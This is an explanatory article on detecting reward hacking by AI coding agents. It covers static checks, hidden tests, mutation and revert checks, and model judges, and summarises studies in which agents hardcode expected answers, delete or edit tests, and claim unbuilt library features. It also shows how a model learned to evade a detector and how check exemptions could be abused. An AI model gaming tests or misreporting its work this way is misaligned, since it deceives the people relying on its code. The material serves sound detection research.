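The simplest check searches the code for words that programmers leave beside unfinished work, such as TODO, FIXME or "not implemented". *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) uses a list of such markers to decide whether an agent has left a function incomplete. The list includes Rust's `todo!()`, error messages that contain "placeholder" or "finish later", and return statements with a comment that defers the work, such as `return None # TODO`.

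Of the five versions of `shipping_cost`, this search flags only version 1, the honest stub whose error reads "not implemented, see open issue 12". It misses the lookup table in version 2, which contains none of the search words. If the list included "yet", the search would also flag version 3, which calculates prices correctly and includes an explanation that zone C has no price yet.

Under the same paper's rule, a function that returns a constant counts as incomplete only if it also has a placeholder comment or similar wording, because the constant may be what the programmer intended. This is a sensible precaution, but oddly, a `voucher_is_valid` that returns `True` under a TODO stops counting as incomplete once someone deletes the TODO.

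Other rules target legitimate stubs. Deslint's *no-placeholder-code* flags JavaScript errors with messages such as "not implemented" or "coming soon", and the recommended fix is to write the function or remove the unreachable branch. This makes sense before a release, but an agent that only has to clear the warning could replace the error with `return true`.

### Classifying a function's body

A parser turns source code into a syntax tree, which shows the statements in each function and the parts of each statement. The tree for version 2 contains a function with two parameters and a single statement that returns an entry from a table. A checker can use this structure to estimate how much work a function does.

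Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, sorted functions by the statements in their bodies to measure how often small language models leave code unfinished. They used five classes and counted three of them as stubs:

| Class | What the body contains | Stub? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | no statements | yes |
| Output-only or trivial | only printing, constant return values or bare declarations | yes |
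| Placeholder | wording such as "in a real implementation", "simulate" or "TODO" | yes |
| Minimal | a few statements, without branches or loops | no |
| Logic | branches or loops, or at least three non-trivial statements | no |

The researchers gave four models 166 sections from 11 public requirements documents, for systems such as a web store and a password manager. Each model planned up to five functions per section, then explained each one and wrote it in C++. It did this once with a general prompt and once with a prompt that asked for secure, defensive code. The models wrote 5,145 functions in total. Stubs made up 27.8% of those written under the general prompt and 28.5% of those written under the secure one. About two thirds of the stubs were empty. OpenCoder had the highest stub rates, 40.9% under the general prompt and 49.2% under the secure one.

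These models had 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and ran on a laptop, so the rates don't describe frontier agents. They also had only one attempt at each function. When the researchers sent compiler errors back to three of the models for two rounds of repairs, the share of stubs and missing functions under the general prompt fell from 28.1% to 16.5%.

To check the classifier, two annotators independently judged 100 functions by hand, 20 from each class, without seeing the model, the prompt or the automatic label. The classifier had called 60 of them stubs. One annotator agreed on 39 of the 60 and the other on 49, a precision of 65% and 82%. The classifier had found 91% of the functions that the first annotator considered stubs and 86% of those that the second did. The annotators agreed with each other fairly well, with a kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

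The classifier therefore over-counts stubs, at least in this sample. Its precision may be higher on the full set, because empty functions are probably the easiest to judge, and they made up about two thirds of the stubs in the full set but only a third in the sample.

Even a perfect version of this classifier would measure incompleteness rather than evasion. An empty body hides nothing from a programmer who opens the file. But the classifier would label neither fake a stub. The special-cased `shipping_cost` would count as logic because it has a branch for each tested parcel, and the lookup table would count as minimal.

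Comparing the code with the model's explanation comes closer to detecting evasion. Mahmud and colleagues show a function that was supposed to validate a web page. The model's explanation described parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, but the code was just some comments and `return true`. Under the secure prompt, a pattern search found no check in half of the functions whose explanations mentioned one. The search was crude, and nobody verified its results by hand.

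### Comparing the code with the tests

The auditor built by Yao and colleagues looks for hardcoded answers by literal matching, which compares the literals in the agent's code (the numbers and strings written directly into it) with the expected values in the tests.

The shop's tests expect 5, 11 and 9, and version 2 contains all three. Version 3 contains 3, 5 and 2, so it matches on the 5, even though its 5 is the base price for zone B and the test expects 5 as the full price of a 1 kg parcel to zone A. Version 4 also matches on the 5, which it returns whenever the price service fails. The honest function (version 3) and the silent fallback (version 4) therefore both match one number out of three.

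Looking for test inputs stored with their expected answers can help. Version 2 stores `(4, "A"): 11`, which reproduces a whole test case, while version 3 contains no such pair. But the correct function that looks up the shop's three box prices also reproduces every test case. An agent can also avoid a match by writing 11 as `3 + 8`. Some cheats contain no expected values, such as the objects in ImpossibleBench that compare as equal to every string.

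### Reading the diff

A diff, the list of lines a change adds and removes, can reveal test tampering that a check of the finished program would miss. A checker can flag deleted tests, removed assertions, new skip markers and changed expected values. Yao and colleagues also tell their auditor to look for weaker build or type-checking settings, and for new hooks in `conftest.py`, a file pytest loads automatically that can change test results.

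But a diff doesn't show whether an edit is right. The legitimate change from 5 to 6 after the shop's price rise looks much like the change from 9 to 7 that hid a bug. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in SymPy, a mathematics library, that required `Min()` to raise an error when called without arguments. An agent changed the test to expect a value. This looks like tampering, but the project's own fix had also removed the error.

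Kim and colleagues applied a deliberately broad set of such rules to 2,499 runs of FrogNano, a small coding agent, and the rules flagged 546. A model judge then confirmed 31 of these as reward hacking, a precision of 5.7%. Many false alarms came from ordinary use of a project's history, new regression tests and properly limited special cases. The rules also covered searches for published fixes, so the figure doesn't measure the precision of the stub rules alone.

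A diff checker can also look for new code that swallows exceptions, meaning that it catches errors without reporting them or passing them on. A rule that flags only empty handlers will miss version 4, whose handler contains `return 5`. A rule that flags any handler that catches every error and returns a constant will find version 4, but it will also flag the flat charge of 8 that the shop asked for.

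### Finding functions that nothing calls

An agent can write a correct function and never connect it to the program. Suppose `voucher_is_valid` works and has good tests, but the checkout never calls it. If the agent reports that customers can now use vouchers, the report is false.

To catch this, a checker lists the functions that a change adds and searches the project for calls to each one. It has to ignore calls from tests, or a function that only its own tests call would appear to be in use. This check can't tell the versions of `shipping_cost` apart, because the checkout can call either a fake or a real function.

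Dead-code tools also have trouble with functions that other programs are supposed to call. *Finding Plotholes in AI-Assisted Code* describes adding a fake function to a project, which a dead-code tool didn't flag. Claude Code pointed out that staticcheck, another checker, doesn't flag exported functions (those that code elsewhere can call) either. An unused function can also be legitimate, for example when the button for a feature hasn't been added yet.

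The other checks give these results for the five versions:

| Version | Marker | Body class | Expected values found | Catches every error and returns a constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Honest stub | yes | placeholder | 0 of 3 | no |
| 2. Lookup table | no | minimal | 3 of 3 | no |
| 3. Real function with a stated limit | no | logic | 1 of 3 | no |
| 4. Silent fallback | no | logic | 1 of 3 | yes |
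| 5. Test double | no | minimal | 3 of 3 | no |

Only the file's location separates versions 2 and 5.

### Results from a model told to cheat

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested similar checks on a large scale in *HACKTRACE*. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to make the tests for contest problems pass "by any means necessary". The model could edit the tests in one setting but not in the other. GPT-5.4 judged most of the runs and labelled those in which the model took a shortcut, whether or not the shortcut worked.

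The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the final files. One used 15 measures of how the tests had changed, taken from their syntax trees. Another used seven measures of the solution, such as the share of expected outputs it contained and whether it read its input at all. The scores below give the chance that a classifier rates a cheating run as more suspicious than an honest run on the same problem, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

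| What the classifier used | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes to the tests | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| Literals and structure of the solution | 0.614 | 0.978 |
| Both | 0.991 | 0.973 |

Each set of measures works well against one way of cheating and poorly or not at all against the other. The scores probably overstate how well the measures work, because the judge that supplied the labels had seen the same comparison of the tests' syntax trees. In the read-only setting, the model was also told in the prompt that it could print the expected outputs, so it did not need to disguise them.

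Jiang and colleagues also trained the model further with penalties based on detectors' scores. The model learned to evade a detector that relied on word frequencies. By step 240, that detector gave low scores to 339 of 344 shortcuts, mostly in code that no longer had comments, and cheating had returned to 46% of passing training runs. The detector that combined both sets of measures remained effective over the same period. Penalising markers during training could therefore produce a model that takes the same shortcuts but no longer labels them.

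A match also doesn't prove that the suspicious code made the tests pass. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) notes that the code may never run, may not affect the result, or may be unnecessary because the solution is correct. The study therefore counts a match as a confirmed hack only if the submission also passes a weak evaluation and fails a stricter one.

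### Tools that developers can install

scanaislop offers aislop, a free scanner that combines text patterns, syntax trees and existing code checkers into a score from 0 to 100. It doesn't use a language model. Its rules cover TODO stubs, swallowed exceptions and unused exports, along with formatting and security. The package page for aislop lists more than 50 rules and adds hidden fallbacks. The score isn't a measure of honesty, and the lookup table in version 2 contains none of the patterns just named.

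ecosyste.ms' *aislop* (2026), a copy of the project's description, gives no precision or recall for the scanner. It mentions a research programme that scans open-source projects, classifies the findings and fixes noisy rules. It also explains how to run the scanner after every edit and send the results to the agent. An agent warned about a TODO may finish the work, but it can also clear the warning by deleting the comment.

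Plothole looks for the same kinds of unfinished code, but it uses a language model, Devstral, to read each file instead of applying rules. In one scan of 98 files, it reported 11 problems. Four were in test files, including two uses of `NotImplementedError`. The only one it rated as serious was the comment "Get dashboard data", which Claude Code judged an ordinary description of finished code. Plothole's developer had not yet measured its accuracy.

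Swarm Orchestrator has the most data. It reads pull requests in JavaScript and TypeScript. *Audit AI-generated PRs before you merge them*, an article about version 10.3, lists four default checks:

- a new `catch` block that is empty or contains only a comment
- a mock of a module that doesn't exist in the project
- a claimed fix that changes tests without source code, or source code without tests
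- a renamed function whose callers still use the old name

In that article, the tool had a precision of 10% and a recall of 50% on 205 real pull requests, 10 of them broken, which means 5 correct flags and about 45 false alarms. An AI judge supplied the labels, and no human had reviewed them.

By version 11.1 the tool had eleven checks, eight of them on by default. According to devops-actions' *Falsifying Swarm Orchestrator* (2026), it caught 253 of 300 cheats that its developers had planted in real pull requests. Two of the twelve kinds of cheat had no pattern that a rule could find, and a language model caught 20 of the 50 cheats of those kinds. The tool raised two false alarms in a sample of only 18 pull requests, or 0.11 per pull request. Planted cheats are probably easier to find than real ones, because the developers chose the kinds.

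In *Catching the shortcuts AI coding agents take to look done*, Kinnard reports that the tool flagged 67 of 72 pull requests known to be bad, while the code checkers Semgrep and ESLint together produced one finding. But a flag doesn't show that the tool found the actual fault, and the project's summary lists only four confirmed cheats in real pull requests. None of the tool's detectors has reached the 90% precision the project requires for a detector to block a change on its own, so its findings are advisory by default.

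### Why most alarms can be false

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it has high recall and a low false-alarm rate. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes for the shop, and 20 contain an evasive stub. A detector with 90% recall finds 18 of them. If it also flags 5% of the other 980 changes, it raises 49 false alarms. Its precision is 18 / (18 + 49), or 27%.

In general, if p is the share of changes that are evasive, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate:

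precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The imaginary detector is close to a real one. The combined classifier from Jiang and colleagues reached 94% recall at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the researchers also tested stricter settings. If it performed equally well on the shop's 1,000 changes, the results would be:

| False-alarm rate | Recall | Evasive stubs found | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
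| 5% | 94% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 1% | 75% | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The 5% setting would have a precision of about 82% on the researchers' own test data, where about a fifth of the runs involved cheating. Precision measured on such data is therefore a poor guide to precision in a project where cheating is rare.

Whether 28% is good enough depends on how the alarms are used. A reviewer who reads only the 68 flagged changes instead of all 1,000 will find 19 of the 20 stubs, which is a good use of time. A tool that automatically rejected those 68 changes would block 49 acceptable ones.

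### Exemptions and how agents could abuse them

The shop could reduce false alarms by exempting code where stubs usually belong. Test folders are the obvious case, since four of Plothole's eleven findings came from test files. The exemption should cover markers and stored answers but not changes to the tests themselves, or it would also hide tampering. An agent could abuse it by keeping a fake in the test folder and using it in the live shop:

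```python
# shop/checkout.py
from tests.test_checkout import quote
```

A rule against importing test code into production files would catch this.

Abstract methods also need an exemption, because they are supposed to be empty. A checker can recognise them in Python by the label `@abstractmethod`. But an agent could put that label on unfinished code in an ordinary class:

```python
class CardPayment:
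    @abstractmethod
    def charge(self, amount):
        pass
```

Python enforces the label only in classes set up for it, usually by inheriting from `ABC`. `CardPayment` isn't set up this way, so the program can create one as usual, and calling `charge` takes no money and raises no error. The checker should confirm that the class is really abstract and that another class implements the method, then check that implementation for stubs.

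The shop could also exempt markers that link to an open issue, like the one in version 1. Foundry's *TODO/FIXME comments* says such markers may be legitimate in tracked follow-up work, and AI Guardrails' *Rules* requires TODO comments to have a tracking reference, a deadline or both. An agent could invent an issue number, cite a closed issue or open a vague one itself. The checker can confirm that the issue exists and is open, but someone has to read it to see whether it describes the missing work. Even a genuine link should exempt only the marker, because a `voucher_is_valid` that returns `True` under "TODO, see issue 12" still accepts every voucher.

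## Checks that run the code

Running the code can expose faults that match no known pattern, because a lookup table, a special case and an ordinary bug all give a wrong answer for some input. The hard part is finding that input and knowing the right answer.

### Hidden tests

Suppose the shop keeps one test of its shipping function back from the agent:

```python
assert shipping_cost(3, "A") == 9
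```

Version 1, the honest stub, fails with a `NotImplementedError`, and version 2, the lookup table, fails with a `KeyError`. Version 3 calculates 3 + 2 × 3 and passes. Version 4 also passes as long as the price service is working.

The hidden test alone doesn't distinguish version 1 from version 2, but the visible tests do, since version 1 failed all three and version 2 passed all three. An agent whose code passes every test it could see and fails one it couldn't may have written the code to fit the tests. That gap is a good reason to read the code, but it isn't proof, because an honest mistake can produce the same gap. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that the shop charges by weight band:

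```python
def shipping_cost(weight, zone):
    band = next(b for b in (1, 2, 4, 8, 16) if b >= weight)
    return {"A": 3, "B": 5}[zone] + 2 * band
```

This function puts a 3 kg parcel in the 4 kg band and charges 11. It passes the visible tests only because they use weights of 1, 2 and 4 kg.

Agents often submit wrong code that passes the tests they ran. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of the model Qwen3.6-27B at the point where the agent first got a test to pass. In 52% of the runs, the agent had run the file or module that contained the hidden tests, yet 28% of the patches from those runs failed the hidden tests. In the few runs where the agent had tried only its own script, 40% failed. These figures don't separate evasion from error, but ordinary mistakes probably explain most of the failures.

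Passing a hidden test doesn't prove that the work is honest. *EvilGenie* (2025) describes three solutions that passed both visible and hidden tests by exploiting a heuristic. Evaluators can also write new tests after seeing the code, as Yao and colleagues' auditor does.

Code that detects a test environment can also pass a hidden test without working correctly. The `voucher_is_valid` function that checks for pytest's environment variable will reject the made-up voucher "FREE" in every pytest run. Calling the function from an ordinary script, without that variable, shows that the live shop would accept "FREE".

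### Changing the tested inputs

Trying more inputs can help to distinguish the lookup table from the weight-band mistake. There are 20 combinations of the two zones and whole weights from 1 to 10 kg:

| Function | Correct prices | Correct prices not in the visible tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table (version 2) | 3 of 20 | 0 of 17 |
| Two special cases, otherwise 5 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 17 |
| Weight bands | 8 of 20 | 5 of 17 |
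| Real function (version 3) | 20 of 20 | 17 of 17 |

A function that is right only for the inputs in the visible tests almost certainly contains the expected answers in some form. The weight-band function is also right for five parcels that the agent never saw in a test, which suggests that it follows a general rule, though the wrong one. This comparison is not evidence of what the agent intended.

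Evaluators can sometimes change a tested input without working out a new answer. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) does this with logic puzzles about trains. A model saw descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and had to find a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the trains by name with their directions, which satisfied a checker that only compared labels. The researchers renamed the trains and cars, left their colours and other properties alone, and checked the same answer again, which a real rule would pass but a list of names would fail.

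GPT-5-mini gave no such lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. GPT-5 once wrote its list as a long series of "or" conditions, each naming a particular car. A reader might take that for a real rule, but it failed after the renaming. Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of another model. The copy rewarded by the original checker learned to take the shortcut, while the copy rewarded by the renaming check didn't.

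The study covered only one kind of logic task, and software rarely allows such a clean swap. For example, renaming zone A to zone Q would break even a genuine shipping function. But the shop does know that an extra kilogram should always add 2 to the price.

### Properties and generated inputs

Property-based testing checks a general statement like that on many inputs. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, describe its two parts. A generator draws valid inputs, and an oracle decides whether each result is acceptable. Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, draws 100 inputs by default and reduces any failing input to a simpler one. The shop's test could look like this:

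```python
@given(st.integers(1, 50), st.sampled_from(["A", "B"]))
def test_extra_kilogram_costs_two(weight, zone):
    heavier = shipping_cost(weight + 1, zone)
    assert heavier == shipping_cost(weight, zone) + 2
```

The lookup table fails because it contains no two parcels in the same zone that differ by one kilogram. The special-cased version fails because it charges a flat 5 for most parcels. The weight-band function also fails, because its price rises by 4 between 2 kg and 3 kg. The test can therefore detect wrong code, but it can't establish whether the mistake was honest.

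A property can be too weak to expose a stub. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a test that checks only whether a sorting function's output is in order. A function that loses some of the elements passes, and so would a stub that always returned an empty list. The shop's property is also too weak on its own, because `return 2 * weight` satisfies it without any base price. Together with the three visible tests, however, the property determines the price of every whole weight from 1 to 51 kg in both zones. Code that gets any of these prices wrong must fail a visible test or violate the property for some input, though 100 random draws may miss a rare error.

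Coding agents can write tests of this kind. Naziri and colleagues ran Agentic-PBT on ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Of the 136 that didn't duplicate other people's reports, maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected 3, and the rest were awaiting a response. In 78% of the tests, the property came from the program's documentation. This helps when looking for stubs, because a test based on the agent's own code could repeat its mistakes. On *PBT-Bench* (2026), a set of 100 problems with bugs planted in Python libraries, the best agent found 83% of the bugs. Neither study measured how well such tests find evasive stubs. Crude fakes like the lookup table should be easier to find than subtle bugs, since they fail on most inputs.

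When a change is supposed to preserve behaviour, tests can use the old program's output as the expected answer. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, generated tests for 30 speed-ups that agents had written and maintainers had accepted, then ran each test on the code before and after the change. The outputs differed in 24 cases, and in 14 of these the agent had changed the program's behaviour without mentioning it in the description. One agent replaced a simple search with a faster one that missed a key inserted in descending order. These are bugs, not stubs, but the agents' own tests included none of the inputs that revealed them.

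### Forcing a dependency to fail

None of these inputs expose version 4 while the price service works. Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see how the program responds, for example by replacing the price service with a saboteur stub:

```python
def test_service_failure_is_visible(monkeypatch):
    def broken_quote(weight, zone):
        raise ConnectionError("service down")
    monkeypatch.setattr(price_service, "quote", broken_quote)
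    with pytest.raises(Exception):
        shipping_cost(40, "B")
```

The last two lines require `shipping_cost` to raise an error. Version 4 returns 5 for a parcel that should cost 85, so the test fails. If the shop checked the price instead, version 4 would pass with a 1 kg parcel to zone A, because 5 is the correct price for that parcel.

The request determines what the function should do after a failure. If the shop asked for a flat charge of 8 whenever the service is down, the test should expect 8. A second test could make `quote` raise a `NameError`, Python's error for a misspelled variable name, to check that the flat charge doesn't also hide programming mistakes.

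The same method works on the `save_order` function that returned "ok" after a failed save. The shop can make `database.insert` fail and check that the customer doesn't get a confirmation. But someone has to choose which component to break and how. Making a service return a price of 0 or never respond may reveal a different fault from making it raise an error.

Versions 1 to 4 respond to the checks as follows:

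| Version | Visible tests | Hidden test | Extra kilogram costs 2 | Price service fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Honest stub | 0 of 3 | fails | fails | not used |
| 2. Lookup table | 3 of 3 | fails | fails | not used |
| 3. Real function | 3 of 3 | passes | passes | not used |
| 4. Silent fallback | 3 of 3 | passes | passes | returns 5 |

### Replacing code to test the tests

Mutation testing checks the tests themselves by planting faults in the code, as Ning and colleagues did. A fault can be as small as changing `<` to `>`. Each altered version is called a mutant, and at least one test should fail on it. If every test passes, the tests may be too weak, or the mutant may be "equivalent", meaning the change made no difference to the outcome. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) describes the method as especially important when one agent writes both the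 code and its tests.

Extreme mutation removes a function's whole body. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) explains that, for a function that returns true or false, the tool tries one mutant that always returns true and another that always returns false. If the tests pass with both, the function is pseudo-tested, meaning the tests run it but would pass without any of its logic. These mutants are stubs, and one of them is the `return True` that accepted every voucher. The paper cites a study of 19 open-source projects in which a median of 10.1% of the mutated methods were pseudo-tested. Even in ordinary projects, stubs could replace some functions without making any test fail.

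*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses this check to grade tests written by agents. It runs the tests once on working code and again after replacing the relevant code with a stub that does nothing. The tests have to pass the first time and fail the second. In one task, the stub was a mail-handling function reduced to `return 0`. GPT-5.4's tests used messages that were already marked as read. For such messages, the real function also returns 0 and leaves the mailbox unchanged, so the tests passed with the stub in place. The reference tests used unread messages and checked that the function marked them as read.

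Raghavendra and colleagues repeatedly found that agents wrote many tests but gave them weak assertions and rarely checked what should stay unchanged. Tests like these can make a stub look finished even if the agent wrote them in good faith.

A test suite can do well in mutation testing and still miss an evasive stub. The shop's three visible tests would catch almost any small change to the price formula in version 3, and they would catch a function that always returned 5. The lookup table still passes, because its author could choose exactly the answers the tests expect. Mutation tools don't tailor their changes to the tests, so they don't produce a stub like this.

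### Reverting a change

A revert check undoes an agent's change to the program but keeps the tests the agent added, then runs those tests on the old code. If a new test still passes, it provides no evidence that the change did anything.

Suppose an agent claims to have implemented `voucher_is_valid`, but its new test checks only a stand-in, as in the earlier example. After the revert, the function is a stub again, and the test still passes.

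The tool *unfaked* automates this check for Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. In its demonstration, an agent claims to have written comprehensive tests for a function that splits a list into pages, but three of the five new tests pass without the change. The tool doesn't use a language model, and for each test that passes without the change, it reports the file, the line and a command to reproduce the result.

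The tool gives no verdict if it can't make the comparison. For example, the old code may lack a function that the new tests import, so the tests would fail for a reason unrelated to their quality. A new test that passes on the old code can be legitimate, because a programmer may add a test to protect behaviour that already worked. The developer tried the tool on eight commits from three repositories, too few to estimate its accuracy, and found no false alarms among its most serious warnings.

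Qi and colleagues ran a similar check on accepted speed-ups. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old code, they passed there too. This is weak evidence against the tests, since a speed-up is supposed to give the same results as before and ordinary tests don't measure time. But even tests of speed can fail to show whether the code got faster. In rsbuild, a tool for building websites, an agent added a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for a task that the old code already completed in about 0.04 milliseconds.

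Version 2 of the shipping function passes the revert check, because the shop's tests fail without the lookup table and pass with it. A revert check can show that a test depends on the change, but not that the change does what the shop asked for.

### A library that the tests never used

All of these checks assume that the tests run the code the client wanted. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, June 2026), a Microsoft study, examines what happens when they don't. Agents had to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components. The original uses the web framework React, and the agents had to use another, Angular. The instructions asked for a reusable library, not a demonstration page.

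The agents had the original source code as their specification. The researchers checked the result with 222 automated browser tests, all of which the original passes. A browser test can't interact with a library directly, so it needs a demo, a small application that displays the table. The demo was supposed to rely on the library to do the work.

Both agents used GitHub's Copilot CLI, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. Each worked three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs. In the first condition, the agents had no access to the browser tests. In the other two, they could run the tests and see their names and results, but not their source code. In one of these, the instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the other, looser instructions omitted that warning and told the agents to finish when the tests passed and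 they had covered what the task required.

| Access to tests | Model | Tests passed in each run | Runs with unused or missing library parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, with warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, with warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, looser | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
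| Yes, looser | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Without test access, the agents built real libraries with gaps. They had checked their work with their own unit tests, which didn't cover many of the browser interactions. With access, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. In the other run, a GPT-5.5 agent never ran the browser tests, built a library without a demo, and scored 161.

Despite the high scores, the demos often did work that the library should have done. Ma and colleagues read the code for four table functions in each of the 12 runs with test access: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard. Of these 48 cases, 28 did not have this problem. In 12, the library had code for the function, but the demo used its own copy instead. In the other 8, only the demo had the function. One GPT-5.5 run put everything into a single 1,758-line file with no library,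 but its closing message still listed sorting, selection and resizing among the parts it had implemented.

Some good practices disappeared even when the library was in use. All three Claude runs without test access included unit tests and the file needed to publish the library, but none of the six runs with access included either.

### The no-op ablation

Ma and colleagues checked what they had found in the source code with an ablation, an experiment that disables one part of a system to see what depends on it. They replaced a library function with a no-op (code that does nothing) and reran the relevant tests on the agent's demo.

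The clearest comparison is column resizing in two runs that both scored 222. In the GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests passed both before and after the library function was replaced, because the demo used its own copy. In the Claude run, the same replacement reduced passes from 29 to 17, because the demo was connected to the library and 12 tests depended on the missing function.

The researchers repeated this for 15 parts. Disabling any of the three connected parts caused failures, while disabling any of the 12 unused ones changed nothing. The method resembles extreme mutation, but here it also tests whether the program uses the code at all.

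A score can also stay unchanged because the tests are too weak to detect the missing code. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) simulated removing pieces of agents' patches when the agents' own tests still passed without them. Only 57.5% of the removed pieces were unneeded. The Claude run helps rule out this explanation for resizing because it shows that the same 29 tests can detect a disabled function. Selection and sorting had no such comparison, so the evidence for them rests more on the demo's source code, which never called the library.

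The ablation also can't show whether an unused library function works. A customer who imported it might find that it sorts a table correctly. The 8 missing parts are closer to evasive stubs, because the client asked for them in the library and the working demo made them look present. Evaluators could have exposed those gaps by writing their own demo that had to use the library and running the browser tests on it. The researchers wrote such demos to score the six runs that had no test access.

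### Whether this was reward hacking

Ma and colleagues call the behaviour "building to the test" rather than reward hacking, which they associate with exploiting a faulty or leaky measure. Any correct version of the table would pass their tests, the agents couldn't read the expected answers, and the instructions always called for a library.

That distinction depends on a narrow definition of reward hacking. The tests correctly measured the table's behaviour, but they couldn't check whether the library produced it. Rogero defines reward hacking more broadly, as a high score achieved through a strategy the developers didn't intend, and several of these runs would count under that definition.

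The paper also leaves the agents' motives more open than its choice of term suggests. It considers both a failure of integrity and a failure of competence. One GPT-5.5 agent wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which supports the integrity explanation. The confident closing messages could support the competence explanation, if the agents didn't realise that the library was incomplete.

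Eighteen runs can show that this happens, but not how often it happens elsewhere. Each combination of model and condition had only three runs, all runs used the same task, and newer models have since replaced both models tested. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude may not hold for other kinds of software.

The comparison between conditions has another weakness. Agents without test access left no demo to score, so there was no demo in which they could have duplicated the library's functions. Agents that wanted to run the browser tests had to build a demo. Test access therefore changed both the feedback agents received and the amount of code they had to write, and the study can't fully separate the two effects.

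## Model judges that read code and transcripts

Ma and colleagues found the missing library functions by reading the agents' source code, which takes people a long time. A model judge is a language model that does this kind of reading and returns a verdict, such as "honest" or "reward hacking". Unlike a fixed rule, it can take the request into account, so it can accept the flat charge of 8 because the shop asked for it.

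### What the judge gets to read

The same judge can reach different verdicts on the same work depending on its inputs. Take the agent that used zone A's base price for zone B, so that its function returned 7 for a 2 kg parcel instead of 9, and then changed the test to expect 7. Each further input lets a judge see more of this:

| The judge reads | What it can find out |
| --- | --- |
| the final function | nothing suspicious, just a price formula |
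| also the price list | zone B is too cheap, which looks like an honest mistake |
| also the diff of the tests | the agent changed the expected price to match its mistake |
| also the agent's report | whether the agent told the shop about the change |
| also the transcript | whether the agent looked at the price list before editing the test |

Judges rarely get all five. The judge that Jiang and colleagues used to label their contest solutions received more information than most. It got the problem, the original and final tests, a comparison of the two, the final files and the results of running them. When people, with some help from a language model, checked 305 of the runs without knowing the judge's labels, they chose the same label 97% of the time. In 150 runs where the agent couldn't edit the tests, the judge found a shortcut even though the code passed the hidden tests. Labeling runs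 by whether they failed the hidden tests would have missed these.

A model judge can do worse than chance when it lacks the right inputs. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) gave a model the task, the transcript and the final result for a small sample of agent runs. It classified only 36% of the runs correctly, missing 65% of the cheats and flagging 62.5% of the honest runs. Their own system, which also used records from the computers running the evaluation, reached 96%. The gap may be smaller for stubs, since many of the cheats involved stolen answers or interference with the grader. The reason for the gap still applies to stubs, because a transcript shows what an agent tried, but the judge may need the grader's code to determine whether the attempt could affect the result.

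*BenchShield* describes an evasive stub that a judge could recognise without the transcript. The agent had to write a program that decides whether two mathematical answers are equivalent, then run a small language model on some problems and report its accuracy. The agent's program stored the visible examples and, for anything else, searched the running test program for the expected verdict. The agent also created the results file from the answer key without running the model. It broke no access rule, because it wrote only files that it was supposed to write. An auditor recognised the fakes from the finished files, their edit history and a statement of the task's purpose.

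### EvilGenie: a judge, hidden tests and file checks

*EvilGenie* (revised May 2026) compares a judge with two simpler detectors on 154 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The tests for 145 problems are sound, but the other nine have defective checkers that reject some correct answers or include cases that contradict the problem statement. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder with the problem, a solution template, the test cases and the script that runs them, and could edit everything in it. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, as hidden tests.

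On the sound problems, the three commercial agents produced these results:

| Outcome | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hardcoded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the test script | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
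| Deleted the test script | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Hardcoding was far more common on the nine defective problems, where Codex did it four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini twice. Some of these problems are almost impossible to pass honestly, because the checker accepts only one arbitrary answer out of many valid ones.

A heuristic solution has some real logic but doesn't solve the problem in general. For example, it might compute the answer for small inputs and return 0 for all large ones. *EvilGenie* classifies heuristic solutions as misaligned behaviour, not as reward hacking. But code that returns 0 instead of calculating the answer can easily be an evasive stub if the agent doesn't mention it, so the 2.1% figure for Claude Code probably understates how often it faked part of a solution.

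The researchers also ran ten models in the same set-up. Claude Sonnet 3.7 stood out for reward hacking on the sound problems. Later Anthropic reasoning models did it less, but there was no clear trend across companies.

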